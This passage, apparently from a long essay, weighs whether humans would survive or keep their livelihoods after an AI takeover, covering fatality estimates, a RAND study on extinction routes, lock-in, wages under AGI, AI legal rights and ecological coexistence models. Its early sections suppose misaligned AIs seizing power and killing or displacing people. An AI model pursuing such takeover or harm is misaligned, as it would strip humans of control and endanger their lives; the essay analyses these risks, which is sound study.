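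A critic in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) makes a similar point with an analogy to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. If sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that may still be a whole galaxy, and the AI would have to prefer Earth to everything it could do with a hundred billion stars. The reply there is that real concern for others often doesn't work this way. Even people who believe in maximising the total good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That seems true of people, but whether it would be true of an AI depends on how training shapes its preferences, and neither side can demonstrate the answer.

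An AI might also care slightly about the wrong thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. It might then replace humans with a version it liked better, just as people trying to preserve nature might remove wild animals' suffering and end up with something very different. And if an AI acts on its smallest preferences, it will act on the nasty ones too. One LessWrong reader asks why an AI that is one-trillionth kind couldn't also take one-trillionth pleasure in its enemies' suffering.

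Christiano thinks there is around a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, most likely because of conflict among powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but it may allow one of them to take a much larger share from the others. An AI in that position might be unable to spare humans without falling behind its rivals, even if sparing them took few resources. Rivalry can therefore be more dangerous to humans than rule by one agent, if that agent cares about them at all.

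*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs (those that act against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and on average about half of all people would die. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 points of the extinction risk. The rest is split roughly equally between the fight for power and AIs actively wanting to kill people. The industrial figure is this low because the estimate allows an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. Someone who put that chance at 5% would get a much higher total. The numbers help show where people disagree, but they are guesses, and they don't count the loss of control, which has already happened in these scenarios.

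### The argument from other species

A more hopeful argument is that creatures in nature with conflicting aims seldom wipe one another out, and usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring one another. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer who meets a jellyfish generally swims somewhere else, and most people never think about plankton.

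Attackers also tend to lose more as a fight goes on, because their victims hit back. Companies and even criminal gangs often find it cheaper to look for new markets than to destroy a competitor. On this view, superhuman ability would make it easier to kill people but also easier to avoid them or find ways of working with them, so the odds of a bad outcome should stay about the same.

Greater ability can lead an agent to eliminate a competitor it would otherwise have avoided, even if both options become easier by the same factor, because only elimination frees resources. Suppose eliminating the competitor uses 10 units of resources and frees 3, while avoiding it uses 5. Elimination leaves the agent 7 units worse off and avoidance only 5, so it avoids the competitor. If the agent becomes so capable that both options use a hundredth as much, avoidance leaves it 0.05 units worse off, but elimination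 leaves it 2.9 units better off.

The historical premise is also weaker when applied to an agent that can use nearly any matter and energy. Many relationships between species are peaceful because most pairs of species want different things. Supporters of the argument concede that people have destroyed many rainforest species without any ill will, and that an indifferent AI could do the same to humans. Fear of retaliation restrains gangs and companies, but it would not restrain a singleton, which by definition can deal with any threat. The argument is therefore strongest for a world in which no agent has that much power.

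### Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI that wanted to kill all humans might still find it hard to do. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reports on a study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tested this against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

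Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. Disease was a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion, it would have to kill 99.99995%. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing 100%, which they considered a plausible route to extinction. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible.

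Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they deliberately excluded lesser catastrophes. They would count a disease that left 800,000 people alive as survival, though it would be by far the largest loss of human life in history. Their test also doesn't cover an AI taking control without killing anyone.

Their reasons for optimism also apply mainly to attacks on a world that otherwise still works. Scattered communities are hard to reach with bombs or germs, but they all need sunlight. If an agent already controlled the Solar System's industry and cut off the light, living on a remote island would not help. Vermeer's findings therefore make it less likely that an AI could win power by killing everyone, but they are little evidence of how humans would fare under an AI that had already won.

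### How long control could last

Human dictators die and their successors disagree with them, so no regime has lasted forever. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued for a more detailed version of this idea, based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the work people do. An institution run by AGI systems could protect its goals as the space probes would protect theirs, by checking copies against one another. It would not have to hand power to a new generation with different ideas. If it also had no serious rivals, they argue, it could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

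This argument is about what would be technically possible, and it doesn't require the goals to be good. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the related argument that events short of extinction could shape the very long-run future, and that decisions made this century about AI and the settlement of space may have permanent effects.

Such *lock-in* would make the agent's first choice matter much more to humans. A singleton committed to protecting people might keep doing so long after they stopped being useful to it, while an indifferent one would stay indifferent, and nobody could change that. Humans would have lost control in both cases, even if the protective singleton left their population and living standards unchanged.

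Distance is the main obstacle to one agent keeping control. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.25 light-years away, so a government on Earth would wait at least eight and a half years for a reply to any order it sent there. Across the Milky Way, the wait would be up to about 200,000 years. If attacking a star system is much harder than defending it, as MacAskill thinks it may be, a colony that broke away could ignore Earth's orders. Bostrom accepts that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach.

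An AI might avoid this by sending out copies of itself instead of governors. The copies would need no orders if they all wanted the same thing, and Bostrom's definition allows for a singleton held together by shared goals. But the AI would have to trust them to keep those goals while they redesigned themselves for new conditions, and Hendrycks expects AIs to drift when they do that. A colony that came to care a little more about expansion could build ships for over four years before anyone on Earth knew. If enough colonies pursued their own goals, they would be rivals again, and a small advantage in growth would again decide which of them ended up with most of the resources.

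## Whether trade, property and usefulness would protect the weaker party

A singleton could take whatever it wanted without paying. An AI with rivals, or one living under a government it could not defy, might have to buy things from people instead. The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries, gives economists a reason to think people would always have something to sell. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because they differ in what they give up to produce each good.

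### How a worse worker can still gain

Suppose an AI running on one machine can write 100 programs or repair 20 bicycles in a day, while a human mechanic can write one program or repair two bicycles. The AI is far better at both jobs. But it gives up five programs for each bicycle it repairs, while the mechanic gives up only half a program.

Now suppose they trade one repair for one and a half programs. The mechanic spends the day on bicycles and earns three programs, when she could have written only one herself. The AI gets two repairs that would have taken it a tenth of a day. It uses that time to write ten programs, gives her three, and keeps seven.

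Both would gain at any price between half a program and five programs per repair. The principle doesn't determine where in that range the price will settle, and the top of the range falls as the AI gets better at repairs. If the AI learned to repair 100 bicycles a day, it would pay at most one program per repair, and the mechanic could earn no more than two programs a day.

The economics writer Noah Smith applied the principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), an essay that set off a long argument. He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but thinks most people might still earn good wages. In his example, one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the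 patient to the human, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor.

The example works because computing power is scarce and people don't need any to think. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* draws the same contrast between people, who run short of time, and AI, which runs short of computing power. If the clinic could rent another unit for $500, it would have the AI do the engineering and see the patients too. An AI appointment would then bring in $500 after costs, and a human one at most $200.

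Smith denies that any amount of computing power would defeat his argument. He argues that more AI makes society richer, which increases spending and bids up the price of AI in its best uses. He also expects chips to stay hard to make, since the price of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. This reply holds only if valuable new uses for AI appear as fast as the new chips do. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a response to Smith, objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail far from the conditions it was designed for, and a lasting shortage of chips may be one of those assumptions.

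### When a wage is not enough to live on

The mechanic earns three programs a day. If food, housing and fuel take two of them, she can live and save a little. Suppose data centres and solar farms then bid up the price of land and energy until she needs five programs a day for the same goods. Trade still leaves the AI seven programs ahead, and she still earns three times what she could make alone, but she can't survive on three programs a day. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that comparative advantage doesn't let us predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

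Computing power limits only AI, but people and AI both need energy, and Smith sees a danger that the owners of AI might bid energy prices so high that other people couldn't afford food. He mentions India in the late 1800s, where growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions. He expects most governments to step in before anything like that happens. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that it could be read as a case for limiting data centres, so that AI never uses too much of the land and energy people need.

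Matthew Barnett thinks wages too low to live on are more likely than not in the long run. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) sets out his argument, which starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, T is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns the extra output that one more worker would add, which here is aY/L. Barnett assumes that AGI can do every job a person can, including physical work, so building more AGI is like adding workers. If a is 0.6 and labour grows a hundredfold while capital, land and technology stay fixed, wages fall to about a sixth of what they were.

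In practice AGI would also build factories, so capital would grow too, but land would not. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts the share of income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, so c is about 0.05. If labour and capital both grow a millionfold, wages fall by about half while land rents rise about 500,000-fold, so a day's wage buys a millionth as much land as before. General improvements in technology don't change that ratio, because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same proportion in this formula. People would need technology that enormously reduces the land used per meal.

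Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the shortage of land and energy pushes wages down. Without AGI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting labor shortage raises the survivors' wages. AGI removes that floor, because machines replace the lost workers and keep working as long as they earn enough to pay for their energy.

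Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The model can't produce these odds, which also reflect his hunches about regulation, people being slow to trust AI, and customers preferring to deal with humans.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that computers can eventually do any work at some finite cost in computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates all *bottleneck* work, meaning work such as producing energy or food without which growth would stall. It may leave people some *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or crafts, because it isn't worth the chips. Everyone's wage ends up at or below a ceiling:

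wage ≤ (value of a unit of computing power) × (units needed to do the person's work)

In Restrepo's model, a person is worth hiring because her work frees some computing power for other uses. This puts Smith's argument in mathematical form, except that Smith expects the value of computing power to rise without limit, while in Restrepo's basic model it settles at a constant. In an extension where AI also does the science, better technology raises wages along with everything else. In both versions, labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers that might ever exist. On those figures, eight billion brains would supply about one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

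A tiny share needn't mean a low income. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always form a separate zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If the market employs them outside that zone, their work there must be worth at least as much. This holds for workers as a group, though some may lose badly when AI can do the last task they were paid for.

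The walled zone needs land and energy, however, and Restrepo grants that his proof fails if these are scarce, because the zone then has to compete with the AGI economy for them. He doubts the damage would be large, since AGI would help expand the supply of both. He also notes that even without that expansion, the combined income from labour and land would still rise, which would reassure a farmer who owned her fields but not a tenant.

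### Ants and horses

Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts thinks ants could do work worth paying for. She is responding to people who doubt that a powerful AI would bother to trade with humans, and who often point out that humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and she guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. For that they could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. They could also clean the inside of pipes, mend cracks and drive other insects off crops. Humans can't get most of this work by force, because killing the ants would leave none to do it.

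Grace thinks people don't hire ants because nobody can explain the job to them. Even a simple message, such as an offer of honey in the garden if they leave the kitchen, would benefit both sides. AI will be able to talk to humans, so it won't face this obstacle. But she concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, and that humans may eventually have no such skills to offer an AI.

The honey example also shows that a weak party's bargaining position depends on how hard that party is to remove. Ants could sell their absence from the kitchen only because getting rid of them takes some effort. If a homeowner could kill every ant by pressing a button, the ants' offer to leave would be worth nothing.

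Horses are a more worrying case, because people could give them instructions and put them to work for thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that the horse population peaked around 1910 and then fell by more than 80%. An equal fall in the human population today would leave about 1.6 billion people. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things when cars arrived, but according to Smith it didn't save them because they needed stables in cities, where land was growing scarce, and people to look after them. Food was getting cheaper, but the land and human effort had become more valuable in other uses, and many horses were sent to glue factories.

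Some horses stayed on farms where they were still useful. Others survived because people loved them or enjoyed racing or riding them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even this depended on the technology of the time, and that people would have kept fewer real horses if they could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride. They expect an AI to have many such alternatives to humans.

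In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's role on farms had shrunk when tractors came in. The comparison fits Barnett's argument about wages well, but it is a weaker guide to population. Owners decided how many foals were born and which horses to keep, whereas people vote and decide for themselves whether to have children.

Horses also owned nothing. Cars and tractors made their owners richer, but a horse had no claim on any of that wealth, even if its work had helped to pay for the tractor. If horses had owned shares in Ford, the income could have supported them after their work was no longer needed.

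### Living on capital

Hanson thinks humans could retire in this way. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by *ems*, computer emulations of human brains, which compete until they earn barely enough to keep running. Humans can't match them at work, so they live on their investments. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared living among highly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals and doesn't need them to share his values, but he does need them to respect his property. Hanson hopes robots will respect human property because they will need the same law to keep peace with one another.

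Capital would certainly pay better than it does now. In rich countries it has earned between 20% and 40% of national income, and workers have received the rest. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain in their essay that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital has tended to lower its returns and raise wages. Once robots can use the extra hammers, capital's share of income rises toward 100%. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off as a result, even as their wages collapse. They were writing on the blog of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a reason to be optimistic, though they may still be right.

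Whether most people benefit depends on what they own. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Poorer Americans hold most of their wealth in things such as their homes, and Trammell points out that a cheap house doesn't help make robots. Poor countries have been catching up by putting their plentiful workers to better use, and they would lose that route to growth.

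Even people with some capital could run into trouble if they have to live on it. Suppose a couple's savings earn 10% a year and they spend half of the return, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. If the rent on land rises by 9% a year, after about 60 years their savings will buy only a tenth as much land as they did at the start. The couple would be safer if they owned the land they lived on and the fields that grew their food.

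Governments could tax the owners of capital and share out the money. Trammell thinks this would be easier in one respect than it is today, because nobody would need high pay as a reward for hard work. But robot factories can go almost anywhere, which would make capital hard to tax. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If she sends all new investment to the other, it will hold twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. Natural resources such as land can't move, but a tax on them could raise no more than they earn, which is currently about 5% of income.

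Trammell worries mainly about which humans will own the capital. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), commenting on his essay, expects AIs to own the capital instead, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AIs will understand their value sooner than people do. Human investors would keep selling too cheaply and buying too late, until their share was close to zero. This assumes that AIs can own things, or at least control them in practice, and some legal scholars want to give them the right to own property.

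### Giving AIs legal rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting humans by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them. Corporations already have these rights. The argument is based on a simple game.

Without such rights, humans and an AI with different goals face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

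A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in exchange for some computing time. Suppose each bargain is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking, and both can keep trading. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace is then the best option for both.

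The proposal makes peace possible in the game, but not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if each side trusts the other not to attack.

The result also depends on the parties being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people put on later gains, and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, and attacking yields more. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade, which is easy to achieve if the parties make thousands of trades a year but much harder if they make a few dozen.

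For trade to keep the peace, both sides must also expect it to go on indefinitely, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If the two sides could foresee the last worthwhile trade, each would have a reason to attack just before it. Knowing this, each would want to attack a little earlier, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable long after AIs are better at everything.

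I think the harder problem is that trade would protect the weaker party only if the stronger party gained more from trading than from taking what the weaker party has.

In the earlier example the AI gains seven programs a day by trading with the mechanic. If it could gain 20 by covering her land with solar panels, her skill at repairing bicycles would not protect her, and she would have to rely on the courts.

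Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In a review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. This evidence all concerns groups of humans, who are roughly equal in ability and continue to need one another.

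The Portuguese Inquisition shows how little property can protect a weak group. It targeted wealthy merchants from Jewish families because it could seize everything they owned, and it used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal, and the country lost much of its commercial class. Trade with the persecuted merchants had benefited Portugal as a whole, but the Inquisition gained from robbing them, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

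Legal rights for AIs also have a drawback. An AI that can own property can save and reinvest, so property rights that made war less likely could also speed up the decline in humans' share of wealth. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein and proposes giving AIs an inalienable right to own their weights, the numbers that training produces, and the computing power they need to exist. It suggests, much as Hanson does, that AIs would stay loyal to such a settlement partly because it protected them from one another. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, instead wants to ban legal personhood for AI altogether, a demand it makes in its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites.

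### Why governments look after people

People can live on investments, welfare or legal rights only while a government keeps upholding them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and some degree of consent. If AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually serve human interests less, even without an AI coup.

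Restrepo observes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI world their absence would make little difference to it. A strike there would achieve nothing. Some political economists think democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. Trammell considers the worry that democracy might disappear along with that power.

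He replies that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. For example, AI may make it easier for a disgruntled person to build a biological weapon. He isn't recommending blackmail. He thinks a society with some imagination could find a way to keep real power widely shared, much as people started going to the gym when they lost the exercise they used to get from physical work.

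The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* finds this unconvincing. Biological weapons kill people, so they would do little harm to a state that ran mostly on machines. If the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to want fewer people at liberty. Several things besides elections now keep governments under human control. Human officials do the state's thinking, human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and crowds can revolt. The commenter expects all of these to weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income falls, so people couldn't count on one to make up for the loss of another.

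People can be safe without being useful. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments pay them and protect their savings. But pensioners vote, they have children who work, and the people who run the government expect to grow old themselves, whereas an AI would not expect to become human. People still have bargaining power for now and could use it to write protections into law, but those protections would last only as long as whoever controlled the courts and police chose to uphold them.

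## When competing populations can coexist

Many weaker animal species have lived beside stronger competitors for thousands of years without laws or courts to protect them. Ecologists have spent about a century working out when this can happen. In doing so, they have tested the two assumptions that the argument from selection needs to infer extinction from a falling share. The first is that the competing forms share a resource and use all of it. The second is that the older form's disadvantage stays the same however rare it becomes.

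### Gause's test tubes

The Moscow biologist Georgy Gause described the classic experiments in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He kept two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled creatures that eat bacteria, in tubes holding about a teaspoon of liquid. Every day he replaced the liquid with a fresh batch containing a fixed dose of bacteria. He also took out a tenth of the animals, counted them and destroyed them.

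Living alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. (Gause compared volumes because one *P. caudatum* is more than twice the size of one *P. aurelia*.) When Gause put them together, both grew for about five days, until *P. aurelia* had reached 65 units and *P. caudatum* 25. By then they were eating all the food. *P. caudatum* needs 1.64 times as much food per unit of volume, so its 25 units ate as much as 41 units of *P. aurelia* would have. Added to the 65 units of *P. aurelia*, that makes 106, almost exactly the 105 the tube could support. After that, either species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. caudatum* dwindled to nothing.

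In Gause's explanation, each daily sample removed a tenth of the animals and freed a little food, and *P. aurelia* took more than its share because it multiplied faster. This advantage depended on the bacteria that Gause used as food, whose waste slowed *P. caudatum* down. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better, so the winner depended on whether faster reproduction or tolerance of waste mattered more.

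A third species, *P. bursaria*, formed a stable mixed population with *P. aurelia* when Gause fed them bacteria and yeast, according to his later review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*. *P. aurelia* fed more on the bacteria floating near the top, and *P. bursaria* on the yeast that had sunk to the bottom, although either could live anywhere in the tube. If something upset the balance, competition restored it, within limits. *P. caudatum*, which had died out alongside *P. aurelia*, also survived alongside *P. bursaria*, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*

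Yeast may not be the whole explanation. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, found that *P. aurelia* could not grow on the eight kinds of yeast they offered it. That would make the two diets even more distinct than Gause thought, but it also raises doubts about how well any *Paramecium* lives on yeast. *P. bursaria* also gets food from green algae that live inside its body and make sugar using light. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports that *P. bursaria* with its algae coexisted with two competitors that ate the same bacteria, but after researchers removed the algae, one species excluded another. In Gause's tubes, too, the algae may have given *P. bursaria* food that its competitor lacked.

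### "Complete competitors cannot coexist"

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summed up the lesson of such experiments in four words, "complete competitors cannot coexist." Ecologists often call this Gause's principle, though Hardin points out that Gause never stated it in general terms and that the naturalist Joseph Grinnell came close to doing so in 1904.

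The principle applies when two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same niche, live in the same territory, and multiply at even slightly different rates. The slower one then eventually dies out. Hardin thought the last condition could be taken for granted, because no two real populations multiply at exactly the same rate.

He illustrates this with a strange bank that has only two depositors. It pays one 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, it takes $1 million away, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor earning 2.01% ends up with everything, but if they start with equal savings, it takes him about 47,000 years to get 99% of the money.

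The principle is hard to test. If an ecologist puts two similar species together and one dies out, the principle seems to hold. If both survive, she can always say that their niches must have differed, and look for the difference. Hardin accepts this. He compares the principle to Newton's first law, which describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, although no such body exists. He finds the principle useful because it makes ecologists look for an explanation whenever similar species coexist. A reply in *Science* a few months later, also called *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), warned that "a trite maxim like this" could lead people to neglect important evidence.

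That warning applies to anyone who uses the principle to predict displacement. To argue from the principle that humans and AI couldn't coexist, someone would first have to show that the two would be complete competitors, which is most of what is in dispute.

Even when one species is certain to eliminate another, it may be uncertain which will survive. Hardin describes experiments in which Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together for more than a decade. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied, however carefully Park's team controlled the environment.

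### The competition equations

Gause was testing equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had developed in the 1920s and 1930s. For a newcomer (population 1) and an incumbent (population 2), they are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are their rates of change. r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates without crowding, and K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities.

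The other two symbols describe how the populations affect each other. α is the room one incumbent takes up in the newcomers' environment, relative to the room a newcomer takes up there. β is the room one newcomer takes up in the incumbents' environment, relative to the room an incumbent takes up there. If β is 0.05, 20 newcomers use as much of what the incumbents need as one more incumbent would.

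To find out whether the incumbents can last, imagine that the newcomers have reached their full capacity and only a few incumbents are left. Those few can multiply if the newcomers have left them some room, which means that βK₁ is less than K₂. The same reasoning applies to a few newcomers among many incumbents. Both populations therefore persist when

β < K₂/K₁ and α < K₁/K₂

If only the second condition holds, the newcomer eliminates the incumbent. If only the first holds, the incumbent keeps the newcomer out. If neither holds, the population that establishes itself first usually excludes the other.

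The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in these conditions, so they affect how quickly the populations reach the outcome but not whether both can persist. In the compound-growth calculation, a variant that grew 1% a year faster kept that advantage forever. But here the newcomers also crowd one another, and they may stop growing while there is still room for some incumbents.

Suppose the newcomer has a carrying capacity of 1,000, the incumbent has a capacity of 100, and α is 0.5. If β is 0.05, the populations settle at

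N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ) = 950 / 0.975 ≈ 974

N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁) / (1 − αβ) = 50 / 0.975 ≈ 51

The incumbents have lost about half their numbers and make up only 5% of the total, but they can last indefinitely. If β is 0.2 instead, 1,000 newcomers take up the room of 200 incumbents in a place that can hold only 100, and the incumbents disappear.

The incumbent can survive only if β is below 0.1, the ratio of its capacity to the newcomer's. If the newcomer's capacity were 10,000, the threshold would be 0.01. The incumbent can survive less overlap when the newcomer is more dominant.

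Exclusion can also be slow enough to look like coexistence. Suppose the incumbents would grow by 2% a year if uncrowded, but the newcomers have already filled their environment. With a β of 0.2, the incumbents fall from 100 to one in about 200 years, but the same fall takes nearly 1,200 years if β is 0.11, just above the threshold. Somebody who watched for a century would have trouble telling the second case from lasting coexistence at low numbers.

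### Living on the least

The equations do not account for the values of α and β. The American ecologist David Tilman proposed an explanation for populations that compete by consuming the same resource. Each population has a level of the resource, called *R\**, at which births balance deaths. The population with the lowest *R\** wins, because it can keep growing until too little is left for the others.

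In the simplest version, each individual leaves offspring at a rate of aR, where R is the amount of the resource available and a measures how well the individual uses it. If d is the death rate, births balance deaths when

R\* = d/a

Suppose species A has an a of 0.1 and a d of 0.2, while B has an a of 0.3 and a d of 1.5. With 20 units of the resource available, B grows faster, at a rate of 4.5 compared with 1.8 for A. But A has an R\* of 2 and B has an R\* of 5. As A multiplies, it brings the resource down to 2 units, where B dies faster than it breeds.

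The advantage therefore shifts from rapid growth to frugality once the resource becomes scarce, so the form that does best during an expansion may not do best afterwards. Frugality could, for instance, help slower settlers survive behind Hanson's frontier.

Two species can coexist on two resources if each has the lower R\* for a different one, as when one alga can grow on very little nitrogen and another on very little phosphorus. Each must also use relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth, so that it limits itself more than its rival. In *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, the results with and without algae matched what the researchers expected from each species' R\*.

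Tilman's rule covers only exploitation, in which populations compete by using up a shared resource. A population that can fence off the resource or kill its competitors can win without a low R\*. People, for example, can take over a forest from animals that need much less food. The rule is therefore a poor guide to competition with an agent that uses force.

### Niche differences and fitness differences

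Peter Chesson, an ecologist who published an influential account of coexistence in 2000, separates two things that the competition equations combine. One is how much the populations' niches differ. The other, which he calls a fitness difference, is how much stronger a competitor one population is on average, not simply how much faster it grows. Two populations can coexist if their niches differ enough to make up for the difference in fitness.

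For the competition equations, the overlap between the niches, ρ, and the newcomer's fitness advantage, f, are

ρ = √(αβ)

f = (K₁/K₂) × √(β/α)

An overlap of 0 means that the populations don't compete at all, and an overlap of 1 means that their niches are the same. When the newcomer is the stronger competitor, both persist if f is less than 1/ρ. In the worked example, this gives:

| Effect of each newcomer (β) | Newcomer's advantage (f) | Largest advantage the incumbent can survive (1/ρ) | Outcome |
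|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 6.3 | Both persist |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Threshold |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | Incumbent disappears |

A rise in β makes the newcomer stronger. It also brings the niches closer together, so a smaller advantage is enough for the newcomer to displace the incumbent.

Gause's two bacteria-eaters are the extreme case of niche overlap. From their food needs, he estimated the effect of *P. caudatum* on *P. aurelia* at 1.64 and the reverse effect at 0.61, which gives an overlap of 1. With complete overlap, even a tiny advantage would decide which species won. These numbers also give a fitness difference of zero, so the equations predict that neither species would win in an undisturbed tube. Gause removed a tenth of the animals every day, which gave the faster breeder the advantage.

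Niche differences protect a population because they help it most when it is rare. When very few incumbents remain, they hardly compete with one another, and the newcomers around them mostly use different resources, so the incumbents' numbers can recover. The argument from selection, by contrast, assumes that incumbents are at a constant disadvantage. Ecologists can test whether a species recovers from rarity by removing it and then putting a few individuals back, though few field studies do this.

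Niche differences can involve timing as well as food. Desert plants whose seeds sprout in different years can share a patch of ground because each grows mostly while the other is dormant. Predators can also help competitors coexist if they eat mainly whichever species is most common. In one laboratory system, a bacterium displaced its competitor every time the two lived together without a predator, but both survived once the experimenters added a protozoan that ate them.

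### Why exclusion often fails

Many species of drifting algae, or phytoplankton, live together in the fairly uniform water of seas and lakes. They all need light and much the same nutrients, and in summer the nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why a few species hadn't eliminated the rest, and called the problem the *paradox of the plankton*. His main suggestion was that conditions change with the seasons before any species has time to eliminate the others.

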